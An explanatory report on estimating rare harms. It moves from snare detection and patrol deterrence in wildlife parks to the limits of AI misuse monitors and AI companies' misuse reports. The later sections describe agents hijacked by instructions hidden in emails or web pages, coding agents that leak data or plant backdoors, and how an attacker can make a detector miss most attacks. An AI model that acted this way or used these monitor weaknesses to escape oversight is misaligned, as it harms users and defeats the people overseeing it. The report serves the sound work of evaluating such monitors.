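
After three searches, the searchers had still missed 58% of the snares. Habitat and season made no clear difference this time, though the plots varied less in habitat and the rains ended early. Skill mattered more, with three searchers making over 40% of the detections. The best of them had hunted as a child.

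At about four hours per km², a team would need about 11,700 hours, or 1,460 eight-hour days, to search the 2,927 km² sanctuary once, and would find a fifth of the snares.

Real snares could be easier or harder to find than these. The guides said hunters normally crowd many snares into a good spot, and snares close together were easier to find. But real hunters have a reason to hide their snares from rangers, and the searchers in the experiments knew that someone had planted snares for them to find. *Combining Diverse Information for Coordinated Action* (2024), which simulates patrols, assumes that even the best ranger teams probably find no more than a third of the snares present.

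### Correcting a patrol count

Dividing the number of snares found by the detection probability gives an estimate of how many were present. Ibbett and colleagues mention a 2011 survey of the same sanctuary that covered 2,200 km and found 1,300 snares, with an estimated detection rate of 28–36%. The estimate would therefore be between about 3,600 (1,300 ÷ 0.36) and 4,600 (1,300 ÷ 0.28) snares. At the 20% detection rate measured with planted snares, it would be 6,500.

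All three figures apply only to the areas the survey searched. They are also less certain than you might expect from a count of 1,300, because the snares were at only 140 locations. Missing a few large clusters would have changed the total considerably.

Correcting for detection probability can reverse an apparent trend. Suppose rangers walk 1,000 km in one year and find 100 snares, with a 10% chance of detecting each one. Training then raises that chance to 20%, and the next year they find 150 snares over the same distance. Catch per unit effort has risen by half, but the estimated number of snares has fallen from 1,000 to 750.

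### What a fall in finds could mean

Patrols are supposed to deter poachers as well as find snares, so a drop in the number of snares found per kilometre can be a sign of success. But if a park doubles its patrols and rangers then find half as many snares per kilometre, poachers may have set half as many, hidden the same number better, or moved half of them to places where rangers don't go.

Keane gives examples of how poachers respond to enforcement. As enforcement increased in one part of Zambia, poachers turned to smaller animals and to wire snares, which are less conspicuous than their earlier methods. In the Serengeti, hunters travel mainly at night and shift to areas where they are less likely to meet a patrol. Poaching can also decline for reasons unrelated to rangers, such as lower demand for meat or a lack of animals to catch.

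Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, used a simulation to find out when patrol records can reveal deterrence. Because they chose whether the simulated poachers responded to patrols, they could check whether the records led to the right conclusion. In the runs with deterrence, poachers set up to 20% fewer snares after heavy patrolling. In some runs the researchers also made poaching rise or fall by up to half for reasons unrelated to patrols.

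A common test for deterrence is to plot catch per unit effort against patrol effort and take a downward slope as a sign that patrols deter poaching. This test often failed in the simulation because both quantities can drift over time for unrelated reasons. The better test compares the change in each from one period to the next.

For example, suppose demand for meat is falling, and patrols have no effect on poachers:

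| Month | Patrol effort | Snares per 100 km | Change in effort | Change in snares per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 10 | | |
| 2 | 140 km | 9 | +40 | −1 |
| 3 | 130 km | 8 | −10 | −1 |
| 4 | 170 km | 7 | +40 | −1 |

The index falls by one snare every month, whether patrol effort has gone up or down. If patrols were deterring poachers, the index should fall more after effort increases, allowing for the time poachers take to react. Effort mostly rises while the index falls, but that doesn't by itself show deterrence.

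In the simulation, plots of changes in the index against changes in effort sloped clearly downwards when patrols deterred poachers and were almost flat when they did not. When the researchers knew how quickly poachers reacted, changes in effort explained an average of 89% of the variation in the index's changes in the runs with deterrence. The pattern was much noisier when they did not know the delay and had to average effort over five periods. It also weakened when snares lasted longer. If 90% of undetected snares survived from one period to the next, changes in effort explained only 2% of the variation.

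This method helps separate the effect of patrols from outside trends, but a downward slope doesn't show how poachers responded. Poachers who react to patrols by hiding snares better or moving them out of the rangers' way will produce the same slope as poachers who are deterred. Dobson and colleagues treated the whole park as one area, so their model did not include displacement, and they warn that a switch in hunting method can look like deterrence.

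A comparison area can help explain a change in how often patrols find snares. *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* compared two parts of a Ugandan forest, one with signs and one without. In the part with signs, patrols found snares on a smaller share of days in the second year than in the first. The part without signs showed no clear change, though finds there might have risen if poachers had moved in from the other part. This is encouraging, but the study had only one area of each kind, so something else local to the area with signs may have caused the drop.

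### Eleven years of removing snares

Tilker, Niedballa and colleagues studied one of the longest snare-removal programmes in *Addressing the Southeast Asian snaring crisis* (2024). Rangers in two adjoining reserves in central Viet Nam removed 118,151 snares and other traps between 2011 and 2021. The researchers divided the reserves into squares 200 metres across and used repeated patrols to estimate the share of squares that had snares and the chance of detecting snares in those squares.

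That share fell from 50% to 31%, a reduction of 37% (uncertainty interval 5% to 59%). All of the improvement came by 2016, and the share then stayed about the same. Rangers had to search twice as much ground for each snare in 2021 as in 2011. Search effort per snare found is therefore a poor measure of such a programme, because it rises when the programme succeeds.

The study also offers some evidence of deterrence. Squares that had been patrolled more over the previous three years were less likely to contain snares. Arrests in the area are rare, so Tilker and colleagues think rangers deterred poachers by removing snares, which made snaring less profitable. But the removals would lower the number of snares left even if they deterred nobody. The pattern could also arise if poachers moved to less patrolled squares, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have moved to other protected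 areas. Snares remained more common in remote parts of the reserves. The researchers suggest that hunters go there because more animals are left, and possibly to avoid patrols.

Each snare cost about $20.50 to remove and $1.13 to set. *The wildlife snaring crisis* (2017) argues that removal alone is largely ineffective because poachers can replace snares cheaply. The Vietnamese results suggest that removal can achieve more, but at a cost few parks can afford. Tilker and colleagues cite an estimate of 13 million snares in the protected areas of Viet Nam, Laos and Cambodia. At these rates, removing them all once would cost about $270 million, and poachers could replace them for $15 million.

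### When rangers and poachers respond to each other

Stiffer penalties may not deter poachers as expected, even if they cost less than patrols. A simple model from game theory, called an *inspection game*, shows why. Each day, a poacher decides whether to hunt in a valley and a warden decides whether to patrol it. Hunting earns the poacher $100 if he escapes, but he loses $300 if the warden catches him. Staying at home earns him nothing. A patrol costs the warden $10, and poaching does $100 of damage unless the warden catches the poacher. Assume for now that a patrol always catches him if he is there.

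Neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the warden patrolled every day, the poacher would stay home, and then the warden could save money by not patrolling. But if the warden stopped, the poacher would return. In equilibrium, the warden patrols and the poacher poaches at random, each just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing plan.

The warden must patrol on a share p of days that makes hunting worth exactly as much as staying at home:

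100 × (1 − p) = 300 × p, so p = 25%

The poacher must hunt on a share h of days that makes the expected damage equal to the cost of a patrol:

100 × h = 10, so h = 10%

If the poacher's loss rises from $300 to $700, the frequency of patrols, p, falls by half to 12.5%. The frequency of poaching, h, stays at 10% because the penalty doesn't appear in the second equation. Captures also fall by half, from 2.5% of days to 1.25%, so a manager who looked only at captures might conclude that the penalty had deterred poachers.

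This result changes if patrols usually miss. The lower rows of this table assume that a patrol catches the poacher only 20% of the time:

| Chance that a patrol catches the poacher | Poacher's loss if caught | Days with a patrol | Days with poaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 | 25% | 10% |
| 100% | $700 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 20% | $300 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | $700 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 20% | $1,500 | 31% | 50% |

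With a 20% chance of capture and a $300 loss if caught, poaching is worthwhile even if the warden patrols every day. Raising the loss to $700 makes deterrence possible and cuts poaching by half. Raising it to $1,500 reduces patrols but does not reduce poaching any further. In practice, the chance of capture may be far below 20%, because finding a snare does not reveal who set it.

The game also assumes that the warden cuts patrols when they stop being worth their cost. In the version where patrols always succeed, the park has to make patrolling more attractive to the warden to reduce poaching. If a patrol cost $5 instead of $10, poaching would fall from 10% of days to 5%. A park with a fixed patrol budget might not cut patrols, and then a higher penalty could stop poaching altogether. In Keane's simulation of villagers who could poach or monitor one another, changing the fines had more reliable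 effects than changing the fees for monitoring.

### Patrols guided by predictions

Some parks have tested software that predicts where poachers will set snares. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes one such system, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which learns from patrol records and landscape features. Its developers first sent rangers to two rarely patrolled areas of a Ugandan park that the system had marked as hotspots. They then ran an eight-month test in 27 areas, some with high predicted risk and others with low.

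Tests of poaching predictions need to include low-risk areas. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that rangers in a Cambodian sanctuary confiscated over 1,000 snares in one month of testing, but that number alone could mean that snares were everywhere. Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia provide better evidence, because the predictions distinguished well between areas of higher and lower threat. This supports using the system to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show that patrols there reduce poaching overall.

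Errors in patrol records also weaken the predictions, since a square where rangers found nothing may still have contained snares. A contest planned for the Chinese study would measure how well rangers and villagers find poaching tools at known locations. One of the study's calculations favoured hiring rangers over villagers, but it assumed an effectiveness of 0.8 for rangers and 0.2 for villagers. If effectiveness means the share of snares found, the figure for rangers is four times what the teams in Cambodia achieved.

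Concentrating patrols in predicted hotspots can also hide a shift in poaching to other areas. Suppose a park has 100 snares in a valley and 20 in the hills. Rangers search only the valley, where they have a 20% chance of finding each snare, and remove 20. Poachers replace those, then move 60 of the valley's snares to the hills. On the next search of the valley, rangers find only eight. Finds have fallen by 60%, but the park had 120 snares before each search. The software has no new records from the hills, so it still rates them as low-risk.

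The park can check for this by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. If ten patrols each searched a different tenth of the hills, they should find about 16 snares in total, compared with about four before the poachers moved. Those patrols would find fewer snares per day than patrols in a good hotspot, but without them the park could conclude that it had deterred poachers who had only moved elsewhere.

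## Automated AI monitors tested on rare attacks

A company can run an automated monitor over every conversation its AI system holds, but the monitor can still raise false alarms and miss some attacks. Three studies from 2026 measured both problems. The researchers knew which of their test cases were attacks, so they could count the attacks that monitors missed as well as those they caught. They did not know how often attacks happen in practice, and a monitor's hit rate depends heavily on that.

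### From a score to an alert

Some monitors read only a user's request. Others read the record of work by an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, gives them the task and either the agent's solution or all of its steps. A monitor may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, a *probe* that reads the internal activity of the model it protects, or a second language model that judges whether each action serves the user's request.

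Most monitors give each item a suspicion score. The operator picks a threshold, and any item that reaches it becomes an alert. The operator can run the monitor on 10,000 ordinary requests and set the threshold at the score the top 100 reach, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1%. Alternatively, the operator can run it on known attacks and choose a score that 80% of them reach, which fixes recall. The other rate then depends on how much the scores of attacks and innocent items overlap. Some monitors score a conversation as it unfolds, such as the one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which updates its score at each step and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold that the researchers set on a separate sample.

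Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds with a single number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent item. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three innocent items score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairs of one attack and one innocent item, so the AUROC is 0.83. Flagging every score of 0.6 or higher produces two real alerts and one false one. If each innocent item is replaced with a thousand copies, the AUROC is still 0.83, but there are a thousand false alerts for the same two real ones.

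### A good ranking and mostly false alerts

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect on monitors for AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, so that it sends the attacker money or data. The researchers used AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 artificial agent sessions, some of them hijacked. One of their detectors was a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent had used and features such as session length. They set its threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data.

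On 831 attacked and 825 innocent sessions that it had not seen before, this detector had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the innocent sessions. The same two rates give very different precision as attacks become rarer:

| Share of sessions attacked | Real alerts per 1,000 sessions | False alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 80% |
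| 10% | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 192 | 0.4% |

When 2% of cases are attacks, the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every real one, and at 0.1% it raises about 250. The attack rate in the test was close to the one in the first row, where most alerts are real. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the eleven included a check of what would happen at a different rate.

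Precision also depends on how many innocent sessions resemble attacks. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", innocent sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the other innocent sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 7.6% with the test's own mix, in which 27% of innocent sessions are hard negatives. It would be 11.7% with no hard negatives and 3.9% if every innocent session were one.

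The reason is visible in the formula for the odds that an alert is real:

odds that an alert is real = odds that a session is an attack × recall ÷ false-positive rate

Doubling the false-positive rate therefore lowers precision as much as halving the odds of an attack. Two companies with the same detector and the same attack rate can have very different precision because one company's customers do more work that looks suspicious, such as moving money or changing passwords. But the mix of work changed precision only threefold here, while plausible attack rates span several factors of ten. When attacks may be extremely rare, uncertainty about the attack rate matters more than the mix of work.

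A different detector, which read the full text of each session, had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and raised no false alerts. But the program that generated AgentDrift had used different templates for different kinds of session, and the detector had learned to recognise the templates. On AgentDojo, a second collection with recorded runs of real AI models, its AUROC was 0.520, which is hardly better than guessing.

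AlignmentCheck is a published monitor in which a language model judges the agent's actions. It was not trained on either collection, yet it separated attacks from innocent sessions well on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930. It still flagged 17.3% of innocent sessions, so at a 2% attack rate only 9.6% of its alerts would be real attacks. Running the same instructions on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, raised that share to 32% (interval 20–59%), but on AgentDrift the share was only 5.4%. The AgentDojo results come from only 392 innocent sessions.

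All of these figures depend on attackers not adapting. When the researchers changed a single feature that an attacker controls, the simple detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still work on an agent, but the result suggests that a determined attacker could push recall far below 77%.

### Where the assumed base rates come from

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, report a more encouraging result. They tested monitors on coding agents that go "rogue", for example by leaking data or installing a hidden way back into a computer. Their best monitor, a language model that judges each step before the agent carries it out, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. They calculate that 60% of its alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only 0.1% were, the calculation becomes:

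(0.954 × 0.001) ÷ (0.954 × 0.001 + 0.056 × 0.999) ≈ 1.7%

That is about 59 false alerts for every real one.

The error rates are uncertain too, because they come from only 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. Six false alarms in 108 runs are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so precision at a 0.1% rogue rate could be between 0.8% and 3.5%. For half of the alerts to be real at that rogue rate, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that it is that low would take more than 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm. The clean runs also used the same tasks as the rogue runs, and ordinary work might trigger the monitor more or less often.

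The 8.1% is the proportion of rogue runs in the researchers' own collection, 639 out of 7,935. Felicia and colleagues call it conservative because agents failed in 24% to 82% of cases in other safety tests. But those tests were designed to provoke failures, so they are weak evidence of how often agents go rogue in ordinary use. That rate appears to be much lower, since the researchers used artificial runs partly because "genuine rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation" in real production logs.

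*PreAct-Bench* used a similar figure of 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in collections of real user queries. The benchmark tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour by agents, however, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the two rates are different and that 8% is only the closest available proxy. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% at this prevalence, so it raised no false alarms in the test. But even 1,000 innocent runs without a false alarm would be consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. If the rate were that high and only 0.1% of runs were unethical, fewer than one alert in five would be real, given that the model caught only about 69% of unethical runs.

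Abbasi and colleagues say the share of hijacked sessions is small and unknown, and they chose 1% as the lowest rate in their main analysis because of the size of their test set. None of the three studies measured how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, and the 0.1% this section uses for comparison isn't based on a measurement either. A company could avoid guessing by publishing the monitor's recall and false-positive rate on its own traffic, along with precision at several prevalences.

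*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors were for safe runs, but this share also depends on how common unsafe runs were in the researchers' data.

### Alerts on requests that the model refuses

Even a correct alert may concern a request that did no harm, because AI models refuse many harmful requests on their own. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately for requests that a model refused and requests that it answered.

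The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Karne gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available model, several versions of each request and tried each version eight times. A version counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors then scored the requests. Four were "text guards", which read only the request, and three read the model's internal activity. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

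The monitors caught refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones. These are the text guards' results on the versions that the model answered most often, when it answered 340 requests and refused 307:

| Text guard | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

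Llama Guard 3 caught about 80 refused requests and 14 answered ones. About 85% of its correct alerts were therefore for requests the model had already refused, and it missed about 326 requests that the model answered.

Overall recall can be high even when a monitor misses most of the requests that the model answers. On another set of versions, the model answered only 71 of the 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of all the requests in that set, with an AUROC of 0.94, but only 35% of those that the model answered. Refused requests made up most of the set, so they largely determined the overall recall.

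Karne attributes the misses to the monitors and the model treating the same features of a request as signs of harm, so a request without those features gets past both. Adding more monitors helps little because they tend to miss the same requests. Of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. With the same limit of 1% false alarms, all seven monitors together let through more answered requests than the best monitor did alone. Loosening the text guards' thresholds until they flagged 10% of ordinary prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it.

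The gap may be larger or smaller in real use, because benchmark requests are not a sample of what users ask. It also varies considerably between monitors, and gpt-oss-safeguard had nearly equal recall in the first comparison. But the main results held for a second model. For 344 requests, the model refused one version and answered another, and in 297 of these cases two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

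If a monitor catches refused requests more often than answered ones, the confirmed cases understate the share that the model answered. Suppose a company confirms 100 harmful requests in a month, and its model refused 90 of them. Only the other 10 could have given someone harmful help. If the monitor catches 60% of refused requests and 20% of answered ones, there were about 150 refused requests and 50 answered ones that month. Answered requests therefore make up 25% of the actual cases but only 10% of the confirmed ones.

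Karne argues that a monitor adds nothing when it catches a request the model would refuse anyway. That is right if the monitor's job is to block harmful answers. The argument is less convincing if the company also wants to identify dangerous users, because someone whose first request fails may try again. A company could serve both purposes by reporting caught requests that the model would have refused separately from those it would have answered.

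Better training can also shrink the gap. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on several versions of harmful requests and on matching harmless ones, and its recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%. The test requests were not in the training data, but they resembled the requests that were.

### Estimating prevalence with a weak monitor

A monitor that misses many cases can still help estimate how many there are. Reviewers check a weighted random sample of items, over-sampling those with high risk scores, just as the IRS over-samples people with high incomes in its random audits.

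Suppose 200 of a company's 1 million conversations involve misuse, and reviewers can read 2,000 conversations. A simple random sample of that size has a 67% chance of containing no misuse at all. The company's monitor gives a high score to 10,000 conversations and a low score to the other 990,000, so the company instead draws 1,000 at random from each group. Each conversation that reviewers read from the high-score group stands for 10, and each one from the low-score group stands for 990. If reviewers find 20 cases in the first sample and none in the second, the estimate is:

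20 × 10 + 0 × 990 = 200 cases, or 0.02% of conversations

The estimate is right on average even if the monitor is inaccurate, as long as reviewers label conversations correctly. The monitor's scores only determine how likely reviewers are to see each conversation, and the weights correct for that. A poor monitor does make the estimate less precise.

If reviewers also find one case in the low-score sample, the estimate rises from 200 to 20 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,190. This estimate is very uncertain, because one find in 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 25 to 5,500 cases in the low-score group. If reviewers find none, the group could still contain up to 2,970 cases by the rule of three, far more than the 200 in the high-score group.

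The extreme example is a month with only one real case, to which the monitor gives a low score. In 989 out of 990 such months, reviewers would not sample that conversation, and the company would estimate zero cases. In the other month, they would sample it, and the company would estimate 990. The estimates would average one over many such months, which is correct, but each month's estimate would be wrong.

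The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a version of this method every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be selected. The formula adds a small constant to the score so that every item with views has some chance of selection. A language model labels the selected items, and people check some of its labels.

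With the same number of labels, Dobi and colleagues found between 6 and 11.4 times as many violations in three policy areas by using risk scores as by sampling on views alone. In their simulation, where 0.5% of items broke the rules, using the scores made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. But raising the scores to the fourth power, which concentrated sampling much more on high-scoring items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores. The interval widened because low-scoring violations rarely entered the sample and had very large weights when they did.

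Mistakes by the labeller can distort the estimate more than mistakes by the monitor. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of innocent items as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. In the example with 1 million conversations, reviewers with that error rate would wrongly confirm about one conversation in the low-score sample, adding 990 cases to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues have experts re-examine the items with the most influence on the estimate before accepting an unexpected rise. This is a sensible way to remove false positives, but it doesn't correct for violations the labeller missed.

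A formula can correct for known labelling errors:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If labellers mark 0.19% of a random sample as positive, find 90% of real cases and have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence is 0.1%. But if their false-positive rate is really 0.15%, the corrected prevalence is only about 0.045%, and if it is 0.2%, the corrected prevalence is negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that such corrections become meaningless near a prevalence of one in a thousand unless the false-positive rate is almost zero. The study therefore applied the correction only within a group of reports from a first search, about 78% of which were real cases. The correction is stable within that group, but it can't recover cases that the first search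 missed.

For the rarest misuse, weighted sampling sets a tighter lower limit than upper limit on the number of cases. In the example that began this report, the classifier caught eight of the ten cases among 10 million conversations. Suppose perfect reviewers read every alert and another 100,000 conversations drawn at random from the rest. They would find the eight cases but almost certainly neither of the other two. The company could then say that there were at least eight cases and probably no more than about 310. Narrowing that range would require labeling millions more conversations or reliably measuring the classifier's recall.

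### How often a model itself fails

A related problem is estimating how often an AI model produces a particular harmful output. Developers can run the model as often as they like, but a rare failure may never appear. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that 2,000 runs without a failure give only an upper limit on the failure rate.

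*Importance sampling* avoids this problem by drawing outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explain that each output is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs and each failure is 10,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated failure rate is 100 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given question. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the original model and devotes more computation to partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

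These methods can work well when researchers know what failure to look for. Reichherzer and colleagues combined importance sampling with extrapolation from models that fail more often, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates as low as roughly 1 in 100,000. But importance sampling requires knowing how likely a model is to produce each output. Nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for users' requests, so these methods can't replace sampling real conversations to estimate how common misuse is.

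## AI companies' reports of banned accounts and disrupted misuse

Unlike researchers testing a monitor, a company monitoring its own customers doesn't know which cases are attacks. It mostly publishes how many accounts it banned, how many reports it sent to child-protection authorities, and descriptions of selected cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That September it described five cases of biological research that it thought could support weapons development, but neither number is an estimate of how common misuse is.

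### From a conversation to a published case

A case often begins when a classifier flags a conversation or an account. Investigators then read more of the account's activity and look for other accounts run by the same people. If they find a violation, the company bans the accounts, and it may pass information to the authorities or to other AI companies. Later it chooses some cases for a public report. Anthropic publishes figures for only some of these steps:

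| Step | What Anthropic publishes | What its headline figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Descriptions of some safeguards | Conversations checked, alerts raised, error rates |
| Investigation | Accounts of selected cases | Investigations opened, and those that found nothing |
| Ban | Number of accounts, appeals and reversals | Reasons for the bans, and how many people were behind the accounts |
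| Referral | Number of child-safety reports | Number of other referrals, and what prompts one |
| Public report | Notable cases | Confirmed cases that it chose not to describe |

Anthropic also reports on its enforcement under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of its chat service.

People outside an AI company sometimes discover misuse of its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, malicious Android software that used Google's Gemini model to operate a victim's phone. The security firm ESET identified it first, and Google later disabled the assets behind it. Google's analysts also found criminals with a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. They concluded that an AI model had helped to write it, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented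 severity score. They did not think the model was Gemini, and if they are right, monitoring Gemini could not have found the case. Such discoveries add to the number of known cases without showing that a company's own monitoring works.

### What a ban counts

The figures that Anthropic (2026) published in July are much higher than those that Anthropic (2026) had published in January for the previous six months:

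| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but misuse may not have, because the total combines bans for harmful requests with bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. A student who used Claude for homework from an unsupported country could count as much as a criminal who used it to write malware. Without the total number of accounts, nobody can calculate even the share that Anthropic banned.

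Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but appeals succeeded three times as often in the second. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. If the 10.6% success rate applied to everyone it banned, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The real number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

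The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of offenders. *Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another, and some companies do it covertly through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes nearly 5,000 accounts to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and 5,380 to a network used by Moonshot AI. OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to one distillation campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack* (2026). Anthropic linked only nine accounts to a group building software for armed drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

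Bans can also increase without any increase in misuse. If a company closes an operator's account every week and the operator opens a new one each time, that operator adds 26 bans in six months. But large campaigns like those Anthropic describes explain little of its total. The accounts it reports for four distillation campaigns add up to roughly 12,000, or about 0.1% of its bans in the first half of 2026.

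### Known images and new ones

Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative because they separate two methods of detection. From January to June 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from *hash matching*, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for abuse images not on the list, and 193 concerned conduct such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. These categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not explain the other 254 reports.

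Hash matching produced more than six times as many reports as the classifier. Its task is easier because it only has to recognise copies of images that someone has already decided are illegal. The classifier has to classify images that nobody has assessed. Because almost all uploads are innocent, it needs a strict threshold to avoid too many false alerts, and that threshold makes it miss more new illegal images.

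The reports therefore don't show that most of the abuse images users upload are already known. If each report concerns one image and hash matching catches 95% of known images, users uploaded about 13,300 known images. They also uploaded about 2,500 new ones if the classifier catches 80% of new images, or about 10,100 if it catches only 20%. Adding the fingerprints of more known images to the list would also produce more matches, even if users uploaded the same images.

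Tax authorities use the same kind of reference when they check a tax return against an employer's figures. Most conversations about weapons or hacking can't be checked against a comparable list, because a user can phrase a request in endless ways and the same words may be innocent from someone else. Monitoring for such misuse therefore has to rely on methods more like the classifier than the list.

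These reports are also hard to compare with earlier ones, because Anthropic's figure for the second half of 2025 was 5,005 "pieces of content", and a single report may cover several pieces.

### What 832 hacking accounts can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the most detailed figures on misuse for hacking. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They found that 560 account holders had sought help developing malicious software, but only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

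The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned for malicious hacking. The researchers chose accounts they knew enough about to classify the user's methods. The subset therefore probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily. An expert who asked Claude three careful questions and did the rest of the work elsewhere would leave little to classify, even if the attack was serious.

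In the study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The score combines how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Guru and colleagues think attackers are getting more dangerous help from AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose there are 2,000 low-risk accounts and 1,000 riskier ones in each half-year. If Anthropic finds 10% of both kinds, a third of the accounts it finds are riskier. If it then finds 25% of the riskier accounts and still 10% of the low-risk ones, it finds 250 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones. The riskier share rises to 56% with no change in what attackers do.

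The researchers also found that accounts increasingly used methods that attackers need only once they are inside a network. This supports their reading, but it comes from the same accounts and could reflect the same change in detection. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the methods associated with high scores, which could raise the risky share again in later studies. Having reviewers score a fixed random sample of conversations from both periods in the same way would better separate the two explanations.

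### Cases chosen because they are unusual

Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, from spying to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. If the company described six weapons cases one year and twelve the next, misuse could have doubled, but investigators could also have looked harder, or the company could have decided to describe more of what it found.

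OpenAI's threat reports have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. The February 2026 update, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), names seven cases and describes the accounts behind them in terms such as "a cluster" or "a small set". One case involved a single account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement, but that person's documents described an influence campaign with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social-media accounts. OpenAI could see only the small part of the campaign that passed through ChatGPT.

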